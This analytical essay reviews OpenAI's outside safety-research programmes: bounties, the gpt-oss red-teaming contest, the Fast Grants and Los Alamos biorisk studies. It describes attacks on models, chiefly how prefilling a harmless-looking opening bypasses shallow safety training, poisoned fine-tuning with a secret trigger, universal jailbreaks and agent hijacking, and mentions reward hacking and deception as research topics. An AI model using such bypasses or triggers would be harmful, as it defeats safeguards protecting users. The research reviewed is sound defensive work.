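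OpenAI's November 2025 policy treats security flaws differently from flaws in a model's behaviour. OpenAI assigns some security flaws an entry in CVE, the public catalogue that defenders use to track known vulnerabilities. It asks researchers not to publish details of security flaws until it has a fix, then offers to coordinate the timing of disclosure. The policy excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and other faults in a model's behaviour. OpenAI directs people who find these to separate safety channels, with no equivalent promise of a public record.

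OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for risks that don't count as conventional security flaws. It pays for reports of attacks that hijack an agent through text it reads, if they work at least half the time. It also covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents and leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning. The program excludes general jailbreaks, as well as content policy breaches that have no demonstrable effect on safety. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

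Paying bounties for fixable faults is sensible, but the rule favours some safety problems over others. A tendency to flatter vulnerable users, for instance, might cause more harm than a reproducible software fault but have no discrete fix. The size of the rewards also affects what people look for. When the programme opened, Quinn reported a maximum reward of $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security, so a researcher free to choose would usually find conventional security more attractive.

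The exception is biology, where OpenAI runs private bounties for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat a model's protections across a whole set of forbidden questions. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its bounty for GPT-5.5 into a continuing programme that would cover later models, and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants apply, receive OpenAI's fixed biosafety challenge and sign an NDA. Secrecy makes sense when publishing a successful entry could help someone misuse the model, but it leaves the public relying on OpenAI to report how often people succeeded.

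### The gpt-oss contest

The contest OpenAI held in August 2025 was more open. OpenAI had just released the weights of two gpt-oss models, and it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and was separate from the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss risk study. Each team could submit up to five issues, with a written explanation and data that let the judges reproduce them. The judges came from OpenAI and other AI laboratories.

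OpenAI suggested subjects including deception, sabotage, reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) and a model's awareness that someone is testing it. These are closer to alignment research than most of what the bounties cover. Contestants could also work without an OpenAI account, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can test it on their own computer. They can repeat the test a year later and compare results with other people, even if OpenAI dislikes the findings.

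Nils Durner tested gpt-oss-20b for *In AI Sweet Harmony* (2025) and found that refusal rates differed by five to ten percentage points depending on the software used to run the model. A developer's own safety results may therefore not carry over to other people's installations. An outsider with access only to ChatGPT could not have made this comparison.

OpenAI promised to publish a report at the end of the contest and release a set of tests based on the validated findings. Other developers could use the tests to look for the same faults in their own models, which they could not do with a confidential bounty report. The contest was still a bounty in that entrants did the work before anyone was paid, most of them presumably received nothing, and OpenAI chose the model, the suggested topics and the prizes.

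### Researchers whom OpenAI has not hired

Most people who study OpenAI's models have no contract with the company. Its Researcher Access Program offers them up to $1,000 in API credits for work on the responsible use of AI, with reviews every three months. If a model costs one cent per answer, $1,000 buys 100,000 answers, which is enough for many academic experiments, but tests of an agent that works for hours could quickly use up the same sum.

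Credits make research cheaper, but they don't give researchers permission to try to defeat a model's safeguards. A company's terms may forbid such attempts, and the company may close the accounts of researchers who make them. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues addressed this problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. More than 100 researchers and other experts signed an accompanying open letter.

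The paper proposes two commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbor, companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbor would protect those people from losing their accounts. Companies could do this by letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. According to the letter, companies' own access programmes are no substitute, partly because the companies choose who takes part.

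Companies have reason to be cautious, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher and a company often can't tell from a prompt alone who wrote it. The proposal would protect conduct that follows disclosure rules and require independent vetting of who gets technical protection, so companies would not have to tolerate every attack labeled research.

OpenAI met part of the request. Under its disclosure policy, it already welcomed hackers acting in good faith. According to Longpre and colleagues, the company extended its legal safe harbor after seeing an early draft, adding research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. This was a real concession, and few other developers had gone as far. But a promise not to sue does not by itself protect researchers from losing their accounts, which for most academics is more likely than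 a lawsuit.

In March 2025, many of the same people published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes at each company with legal protection for researchers, and a shared centre to pass reports to everyone affected. The centre matters because a technique that works against one company's model often works against others, so a researcher who reports it only to OpenAI leaves the other developers uninformed.

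OpenAI's later programmes resemble some of these proposals. Outsiders can use the safety bounty to report several kinds of flaw that the security bounty had rejected, and OpenAI publishes criteria for them. Yet each report still goes only to OpenAI, which decides whether to reward it and whether anyone else needs to know. Jailbreaks, which the 2025 proposals would have included, remain mostly outside the public bounty.

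### Stronger cyber models for vetted users

By 2026 OpenAI's safeguards had also become an obstacle to security professionals who use its models to test other people's software. Attackers and defenders can make the same request to find a flaw, so models that refuse attackers also refuse some defenders. In February OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduced these refusals for people who verified their identity. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

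Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access. In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse legitimate security work less often, to a limited set of vetted companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that it hoped to use objective criteria and automated checks. However, it still approves each user of its most permissive models.

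The programme became part of OpenAI's Daybreak range in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of advanced security requests. The general GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5 percent with ordinary access and 2 percent through Blue. Researchers who need help with such requests therefore need access to Red.

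OpenAI requires identity checks, legal declarations and monitoring, and in September it began requiring individual users to have hardware security keys as well. These conditions reduce the chance that a criminal will use a stolen account to gain access to a powerful model. They also let OpenAI see the research. In April it warned that its most permissive models might be unavailable to customers who don't want OpenAI to keep any record of their use. A security firm may accept such record-keeping for routine work but object to it when studying a client's undisclosed flaw.

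OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a few approved Red customers and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also demonstrated 948 exploitable flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. These figures come from OpenAI's own research with the model, so they indicate what approved outsiders might achieve with it.

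Trusted access solves only part of the problem that the safe harbor campaign raised. It lets approved people use OpenAI's models to examine other systems, such as Firefox or a water utility's network, with fewer interruptions. Supporters of the campaign wanted people to be free to examine OpenAI's models themselves, even if the company would not have approved them.

### Research funding or customer development

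In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and technical support, a thousand times the size of its original grant fund. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity providers, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI hopes they will use the full amount within six months. The company advertises the offer on its *Daybreak* page as "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative* describes a smaller scheme that gives essential services credits for Amazon's cloud platform.

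Credits are worth less to most researchers than the same amount of cash. Under the 2023 grant terms, recipients could not sell or transfer credits or exchange them for money. Researchers can't pay a student with credits, or use OpenAI's credits to run a competitor's model for comparison. Credits presumably also cost OpenAI less than their face value, since the company pays only for the computing and support needed to honour them. It would therefore be misleading to add $10 million in credits to $1 million in possible cash grants and call the total "research funding".

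OpenAI has a clear commercial motive. Shao reported that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important path to more business sales, and that its new chief revenue officer came from a security software company. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's total. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) invited security firms to build Daybreak into their own products and referred interested readers to the company's sales team. A utility that arranges its work around free Daybreak access for six months may well pay to keep it.

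The security company SpecterOps has combined these roles. By March 2025 OpenAI had hired it to attack OpenAI's own systems in realistic exercises and help create training material for its models. By August 2026 SpecterOps was also a Daybreak partner, and its chief technology officer gave a favourable quotation for the launch of GPT-5.6-Cyber. In November OpenAI announced a similar collaboration, inviting researchers from the security company Cathedral to use its models against its defences. A firm with this many ties to OpenAI is poorly placed to give an independent opinion of it, even if the firm's work is excellent.

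The help can be valuable even if OpenAI benefits commercially, such as by later gaining a subscription. A small water company with one computer technician probably could not have bought the same service, and no other supplier could offer OpenAI's most permissive models. Such users could therefore get much that they would otherwise have lacked. If they find and repair flaws before criminals do, their customers are safer.

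The early cash grants were research funding with some commercial benefit to OpenAI. The $10 million credit programme could be research funding or customer development, depending on whether a team used the credits to answer its own question and publish the result or to process more code. Daybreak is mainly customer development, combined with a large public subsidy for defence. A maintainer who uses it to repair a widely used program does valuable safety work, but usually has no research question to answer or paper to publish.

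## The Superalignment Fast Grants, December 2023 onward

On December 14, 2023, OpenAI opened the *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Awards started at $100,000, nearly three times what each project would have received from an equal split of the original cybersecurity fund. Defenders could use a new security tool at once, but this research concerned systems that did not yet exist, so it was also further from anything OpenAI could sell.

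"Superalignment" was OpenAI's word for alignment research on AI much smarter than its users. The company thought such AI could arrive within ten years. In July 2023 it had formed a team for this work under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

### Supervising systems that people cannot check

At the time, OpenAI aligned its models using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its predictions become the reward in further training. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, and might still miss the dangerous part. If reviewers approve bad answers because they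 look right, the training rewards the model for giving them.

OpenAI named three main lines of research on this problem. The first, weak-to-strong generalization, is the study of what a strong model learns from a less capable supervisor. Nobody had a superhuman model to test, so OpenAI's team used a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. If the larger model simply copies the small one, it will repeat the mistakes, but it may do better if it can use what it already knows to work out what the labels were meant to convey.

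The team measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the small model scores 60 percent on a test, and the large model scores 90 percent after training on correct labels. If the large model scores 81 percent after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70 percent of the gap. In its first experiments, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With one of the team's methods, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was far better than the smaller model but worse than GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

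OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect. Future models may imitate human errors better than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors, which would make the real problem harder. OpenAI invited other researchers to fix such differences. It released its code and presented the grants as a way to start more research in the area.

Interpretability, the second line of research, is the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI asked whether it could lead to an AI lie detector. In a simple version, researchers record a model's internal activity as it processes thousands of statements known to be true or false, then train a small classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones by that activity. If the model later tells a user that a bridge design is safe while its internal activity resembles the pattern for false statements, the classifier's output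 can serve as a warning even if the user knows no engineering. But the classifier may have learned to detect something else that the false statements had in common, such as unusual wording.

The third, scalable oversight, uses AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. One example is OpenAI's own *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which thanks Leike and Sutskever for their vision of superalignment. OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code, so that a reviewer could start from a list of suspected bugs. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

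OpenAI's list also included honesty, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack), tests of models, and whether a chain of thought reflects a model's actual reasoning. OpenAI described the list as incomplete, so applicants could propose other topics.

### Money and conditions

OpenAI ran the programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the OpenAI staff who set it up, wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023) that he was "very grateful to Eric Schmidt for the support". Neither that post nor OpenAI's announcement broke down the $10 million by funder. A claim that at least half came from Schmidt's side is unconfirmed. If it is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

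In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk given five days before the grants launched, Burns (2023) mentioned more than $2 million in prizes. According to a later note on the transcript, that money went to the Fast Grants instead. The change favoured people without other income, who could not afford to work for a prize they might never win.

Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. The full $10 million would have covered five of the largest grants, 100 of the smallest or 66 student fellowships.

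Applicants did not need experience in alignment research, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people new to the subject. It accepted applications until February 18, 2024, and promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline. Universities passed the call on to their researchers. Northwestern University listed it among funding opportunities, and so did the University of Nairobi, in a notice titled *Super alignment Fast Grants*. It mattered that the call reached Kenya because OpenAI's GPT-4 red teamers had mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries. However, the notice doesn't show that anyone there applied or won a grant.

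The grants had much less restrictive terms than the Red Teaming Network. In its answers to applicants' questions, OpenAI asked grantees for a brief email every quarter and expected them to publish their results, or otherwise make them public, at the end of the grant. OpenAI also hoped to pay the fellowship's computing money directly to students, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it.

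OpenAI would invite winners to a Slack workspace with other grantees, OpenAI staff and other alignment researchers. It also planned office hours with its researchers. For a newcomer to the field, an hour with someone who had already tried an idea might save months. This contact would also bring grantees closer to OpenAI's view of which problems mattered, though no rule required them to share it.

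### A weakness in the first few words

OpenAI wrote its launch pages before it chose the winners, and it remains unclear how many applications it received, how many grants it awarded and how much it paid in total. Recipients are known mainly from the acknowledgements in their papers and from university news. These sources overrepresent projects that went well, because grantees who published nothing do not appear in paper acknowledgements.

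The best documented case is at Princeton University, where Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda both had support from a Fast Grant. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked why small changes could undo a model's safety training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences those that follow. The team compared the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training at each position in an answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and then shrank. Safety training had mostly taught the models to open with a phrase such as "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal followed from that opening.

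This pattern helps to explain several known attacks. For example, some services let a user write the beginning of the model's answer. A user who writes a cheerful opening to a forbidden answer bypasses the part that safety training changed most, and the model may continue from there. Qi and colleagues proposed two remedies. One was to train models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that a model learns to stop partway through.

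The other remedy concerns fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a finished model further on its own examples. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in those examples with the same weight. The Princeton method changes the weight as training proceeds:

weight = 2 × (1 − σ(βr))

Here r is the natural logarithm of the token's new probability divided by its original one, σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β sets how strict the constraint is at that position. When training starts, r is 0 and the weight is 1, as in ordinary training. Once a token has become about 2.7 times as likely, r is 1 and the weight falls to 0.24 if β is 2, but only to 0.95 if β is 0.1. The team used higher values of β for the first five tokens, so a customer's data could change the body of an answer much more than its opening.

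The team tested the method on Llama 2 and Gemma, models from Meta and Google. These are the results for Llama 2, where "harmful answers" means the percentage of harmful test requests that succeeded:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, requests containing a secret trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | – | – |
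| Summaries of conversations | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

In the first row, an attacker planted training examples that teach the model to comply whenever a certain phrase appears. The other three datasets are harmless, yet training on the conversation summaries alone raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. The constraint prevented most of that damage. It reduced performance only slightly on summaries and database queries, but noticeably in mathematics, by more than four points.

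Gemma's results were more mixed. The constraint helped mainly against deliberate attack, reducing harmful answers to poisoned requests from 82.3 to 1.9 percent. Innocent data had barely weakened Gemma's safeguards, so the constraint had little room to help. After training on summaries, the rate of harmful answers was slightly higher with the constraint (2.4 percent) than without it (2.0 percent).

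Qi and colleagues suggested that OpenAI could use such a constraint in its own fine-tuning service. A company can enforce the constraint only when it runs the training itself, because people who download a model's weights can train the model without it. The paper acknowledges that attackers may adapt to both remedies.

The question came from the team and followed naturally from its members' earlier work. It fits under adversarial robustness, near the end of OpenAI's list, and is not closely related to supervising superhuman systems. In October 2023, two months before the grants existed, Qi, Henderson, Mittal and others had shown that fine-tuning could compromise a model's safety even when the user meant no harm. Qi and Panda had also written together about images that defeat a model's safeguards.

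OpenAI's money also arrived late in the project. Winners heard by mid-March 2024 if the company kept to its timetable, and the paper came out in June. The acknowledgements list five other sources of support: computing clusters at Princeton and the Center for AI Safety, a Princeton fellowship for Qi, a Princeton innovation grant and a research programme at Georgetown University. The paper would probably have appeared without the Fast Grant, though the money may have given two of its authors more time to finish it or to start the next project.

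Whatever the grant added, the paper won an outstanding paper award in 2025 from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, and other researchers have used its result. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) addresses the same weakness. Its method takes a half-written answer, inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and reads the model's internal state at that point. A simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless answers much more clearly there than at the last word the model had written, and the signal grew stronger as the answer got longer. So a model partway through a harmful answer may still carry an internal sign that the answer is harmful. The classifier is close to the kind of detector OpenAI had hoped interpretability would produce.

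*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the Princeton finding to evaluate a method based on curriculum learning, which means arranging training examples in a planned order, usually by difficulty. The paper measured how strongly training had suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers, up to position 128. Across three models, the new method suppressed the unsafe answers about three times as much in total as a standard method did. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow safety training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Models trained with the new method also resisted attacks that supply the opening of an answer better than models trained the standard way.

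### A paper outside OpenAI's agenda

Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford University acknowledged a Superalignment grant in a very different paper, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024). It catalogues technical problems that must be solved before governments and others can oversee AI effectively. The paper groups these problems by six things that overseers need to be able to do, such as assess a system, get access to it, verify claims about it and keep it secure. It also groups them by what overseers would do these things to: data, computing hardware, models and deployed products.

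Each combination raises research questions. For hardware verification, one question is how an outsider could confirm what a cluster of chips has been computing. For model access, one is how to let third parties study a model without making it easier to steal. Reuel and colleagues point out that some of these aims conflict, and that hardware monitoring meant for the largest AI projects could also be used to spy on legitimate users.

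None of this was among the directions OpenAI had named. The paper even excludes work that directly improves a model's safety. A grantee could evidently contribute to a project far from OpenAI's agenda, including one about how outsiders might check companies like OpenAI. But Schaeffer was one of 33 authors, so the grant can have paid for only a small part of the work. It may have supported Schaeffer's research in general rather than this paper in particular.

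Yu Meng, an AI researcher at the University of Virginia, is closer to the kind of recipient OpenAI described in its call. According to UVA Engineering, Meng had a Fast Grant for a project on aligning AI as it develops. Meng described the wider research as a search for new training methods for superintelligent systems that are "both safe and beneficial". This wording is very close to OpenAI's own, but researchers who already wanted to work on superintelligence would also have been the most likely to apply.

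These recipients followed OpenAI's priorities to different degrees. Meng's project addressed OpenAI's central problem, the Princeton team pursued an existing interest that OpenAI had also listed, and Schaeffer contributed to work outside the list. Recipients therefore had real freedom after the award, whatever influence OpenAI had through its call for proposals and its choice of winners.

### After the team's dissolution

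Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner had left the month before. All three, along with Burns, had contributed to the grant announcement. The programme had therefore lost several of its organisers about two months after the first winners were due to be notified.

OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn the awards. The Princeton paper acknowledged its grant in June 2024, and the University of Virginia was still describing Meng's project as grant-supported in 2025. The team's departure probably had more effect on the help that was supposed to come with the money. A one-year fellowship that began in spring 2024 would have run almost entirely after the team had gone. Grantees could still have talked to other OpenAI researchers, but the people who had defined the programme's questions were no longer there.

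There is no sign of a second round. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship after its first year if it went well, but when it invited applications for a Safety Fellowship in April 2026, it called this a "new program" and a pilot. The Safety Fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, less than half the length of the student fellowship. Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. These are mostly problems with existing systems, whereas the Fast Grants were for work on future superhuman ones.

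The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow. Farrow reported that the company had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. OpenAI must have planned a five-month fellowship before that day, so the timing is only weak evidence that it was responding to the article. The gap of more than two years between the calls is stronger evidence that OpenAI had let its direct funding of outside alignment research lapse.

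OpenAI returned to this kind of funding in 2026 by giving $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund backed by the British government. OpenAI cited the fund's existing grantmaking process and its large pool of proposals already reviewed by experts. An established fund can carry on when a company reorganises its staff, which the Fast Grants apparently could not.

### Newcomers and the funder's agenda

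The best argument that the programme adds research that would not otherwise happen is that it could bring new people into the field. Researchers who already study alignment can apply to several funders with a record of relevant papers, but a physicist or database specialist has no such record, so $100,000 from OpenAI might decide whether that person tries the subject at all. One new researcher could produce work for decades, which a count of papers from the grant year would not include.

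Other funders were less open to newcomers. FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research organisation, runs a grant programme with $12 million from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. Newcomers are unlikely to know such an expert, but they could answer OpenAI's public call themselves with a short application form.

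But the same page weakens the claim that research on OpenAI's chosen subjects depended on its money. FAR.AI funded Nicholas Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, to use weak-to-strong generalization, the first topic on OpenAI's list, to explain the decisions of superhuman AI in games such as chess and Go.

The known recipients are not enough to show how many newcomers OpenAI reached. Qi and Panda had both published on AI safety before the grants began. Measuring the effect would require the full list of winners, their publications before 2024 and their work since the money ran out. If half had never written about alignment before and were still writing about it in 2026, the programme would have enlarged the field. If most had already published on AI safety, like Qi and Panda, it would mainly have helped existing researchers do more.

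OpenAI's choice of topics had advantages too, because its researchers had seen the largest models up close and could identify problems that academics might overlook. They also released free code for studying one of these problems, weak-to-strong generalization. Anyone with two models of different sizes could use it, with or without a grant. The code may have prompted more follow-up research than the grants did, and its availability makes it harder to attribute later papers on the subject to the grants.

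A drawback of a funder setting the agenda is that some researchers never apply. An academic who thought superintelligence a distraction from present harms, or who wanted to study whether OpenAI's release decisions were sound, would have found little encouragement in a call for technical research on superhuman systems. Reuel and colleagues show that grantees could work on oversight anyway, but applicants had no way of knowing that in advance.

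The single round was a more serious problem for the people OpenAI most wanted to attract. A doctorate in the United States commonly takes five years or more, and the fellowship covered one. A student who switched to alignment in 2024 would have needed other funding by 2025, just as the first results were coming in. Established laboratories could manage more easily because they had other grants.

The public also got useful results. The Princeton paper describes a flaw in the industry's usual method of safety training, and other groups have since repeated its measurements on new models. OpenAI helped pay for this criticism and expected the researchers to publish it.

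## Biological risk studies with Los Alamos and others, 2024 to 2026

On January 31, 2024, while applications for the Fast Grants were still open, OpenAI published a study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat. It worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with biosecurity specialists on staff. GPT-4's red teamers had already reported that the model could save hours of such research, but OpenAI had not disclosed how many people or questions that finding was based on. The new study had 100 participants and a control group.

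OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a helpful-only version under supervision at a secure site, while the students used the ordinary version with its safeguards.

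Each participant completed five written research tasks, which covered the stages of creating a threat from the first idea to release. Gryphon wrote the tasks about different biological agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. A Gryphon virologist scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the scores, and a model checked them again. The measures were accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how hard participants found each task.

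With GPT-4, experts' average accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale, and students' was 0.25 points higher. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 for students. Neither group was noticeably faster or more inventive with GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model provided "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant, so they could have been due to chance.

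That conclusion depended partly on how OpenAI corrected for running many statistical tests. For example, five measures on five tasks for two groups of people would make 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, testing each comparison at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about two or three false positives. With 50 comparisons, OpenAI's correction would lower the threshold to 0.1 percent. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction. A study that chose total accuracy in advance as its single main measure could therefore have reported a significant effect from the same answers.

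The correction reduces the risk of a false alarm, but OpenAI wanted the study to serve as a tripwire and acknowledged that, for this purpose, missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false one. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, only very large effects could have reached significance. The students' results are also hard to compare with the experts' because some students spent a lot of time trying to get around GPT-4's safeguards.

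OpenAI directed this careful study, chose its question and published its results. Gryphon supplied expertise, and the participants signed NDAs. OpenAI had good reason to withhold the tasks and the full scoring guide, which could help an attacker, but outsiders cannot repeat the study without them. The most useful result may have been the incidental finding that dangerous information was easier for participants to find online than OpenAI had expected. Because bioterrorism has nevertheless been rare, OpenAI suspected that the real obstacles were laboratory access and practical skill.

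### The plan for a laboratory test

Written tasks measure practical skill poorly. OpenAI gave the example of mass spectrometry, a technique for identifying molecules by their mass. Someone may know that an experiment requires it and describe the steps correctly, but still fail with a real sample. Much of a biologist's skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit knowledge that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words.

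A model's effect in the laboratory could therefore be smaller or larger than its effect on written tasks. It might give correct instructions that a beginner can't carry out. But it might also help a beginner work out why an attempt failed, a benefit that a single written answer wouldn't show.

In July 2024 OpenAI announced a study of this question with Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories. A presidential order had asked such laboratories to help evaluate the biological capabilities of advanced AI. OpenAI's plan (2024) was for experts and novices to perform harmless standard tasks, such as growing cells, as a proxy for more dangerous work. They would use GPT-4o, including a voice system that OpenAI had not yet released, so they could point a camera at the equipment and ask for help instead of describing the problem in writing. The researchers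 would measure how much the model improved task completion and accuracy.

In its own announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only experts as participants, although it justified the work by citing the danger that AI might help non-experts. Both partners intended to follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the company's rules had influenced the research question before any experiment began.

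### Ten novices at the bench

The results came out 17 months later, from a much smaller study than the announcement had suggested. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model they consulted by text, while the other five had only the internet. Each participant tried to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

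| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only | Chance of at least this gap if ChatGPT made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 26% |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% |

The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the probability that random assignment alone would produce a gap this large in ChatGPT's favour, given the total number of successes. With five people in each group, even four successes against one would happen by chance about 10 percent of the time, so only a very large effect would stand out.

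The internet group also nearly caught up on the second attempt. This is equally consistent with the model having no effect and with it helping beginners succeed sooner at something they could eventually manage without it. An expert helped participants who got stuck, which let the researchers observe more of the task but probably raised the success rate in both groups. A lone attacker would not have that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the task was too easy for people without AI, which left little room for a benefit to appear.

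The study was more informative about how people used the models. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, as the 2024 plan had promised, but they found it distracting and mostly fell back on written instructions. ChatGPT also repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The team switched to o1, which seemed to solve that problem, though participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. The published comparison did not include experts, video or voice, and it covered only one task.

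Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested that models might refuse to give detailed instructions for operating laboratory equipment, because beginners struggled to use it. They got the idea from watching people work, and would not have got it from a table of passes and failures. Refusing would also hinder students with honest reasons to ask.

The team went further and argued that uplift studies should not pursue statistical power, because people and circumstances vary too much. This argument is less convincing, because variation between people is normally a reason to recruit more of them, and a company deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs some estimate of the size of the effect. The team also made a more practical proposal, that a consortium could run one or more large laboratory studies, identify the moments when AI helps, and build simulated tests of them that developers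 could run cheaply on each new model.

Without such tests, laboratory studies are too slow to guide releases. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, five months before the pilot appeared. OpenAI had said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it would put safeguards in place while laboratory research continued, and that waiting for a biological attack was unacceptable. Acting before the research was finished was prudent, but it limited how much the published pilot could affect the decision. OpenAI may have known the results earlier, since Los Alamos described the experiment publicly on July 2.

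### Who paid for the pilot and who controlled it

Los Alamos paid for the pilot from its internal research fund, with further support from a laboratory fellowship for Romero-Severson. OpenAI provided access to the models, and two of its employees gave technical advice. All four authors worked at Los Alamos, and the laboratory's own review board approved the research on human subjects. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) credits OpenAI with providing models and insight into how they worked, and the laboratory with providing technical expertise and experimental design.

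The paper does not mention any right of OpenAI to review or approve it, though the partners could have agreed to such terms separately. If OpenAI did review the text, it left in at least one embarrassing detail, the episode of the imaginary red button.

The pilot was more independent than the GPT-4 study because a public laboratory paid for it, designed it and wrote it up. The size of OpenAI's contribution is less clear. o1 had been on sale for about a year when the results were published, so Los Alamos could presumably have bought access to it. OpenAI's multimodal system was a more distinctive contribution, but its interface was less refined than those of public products, and the researchers abandoned it.

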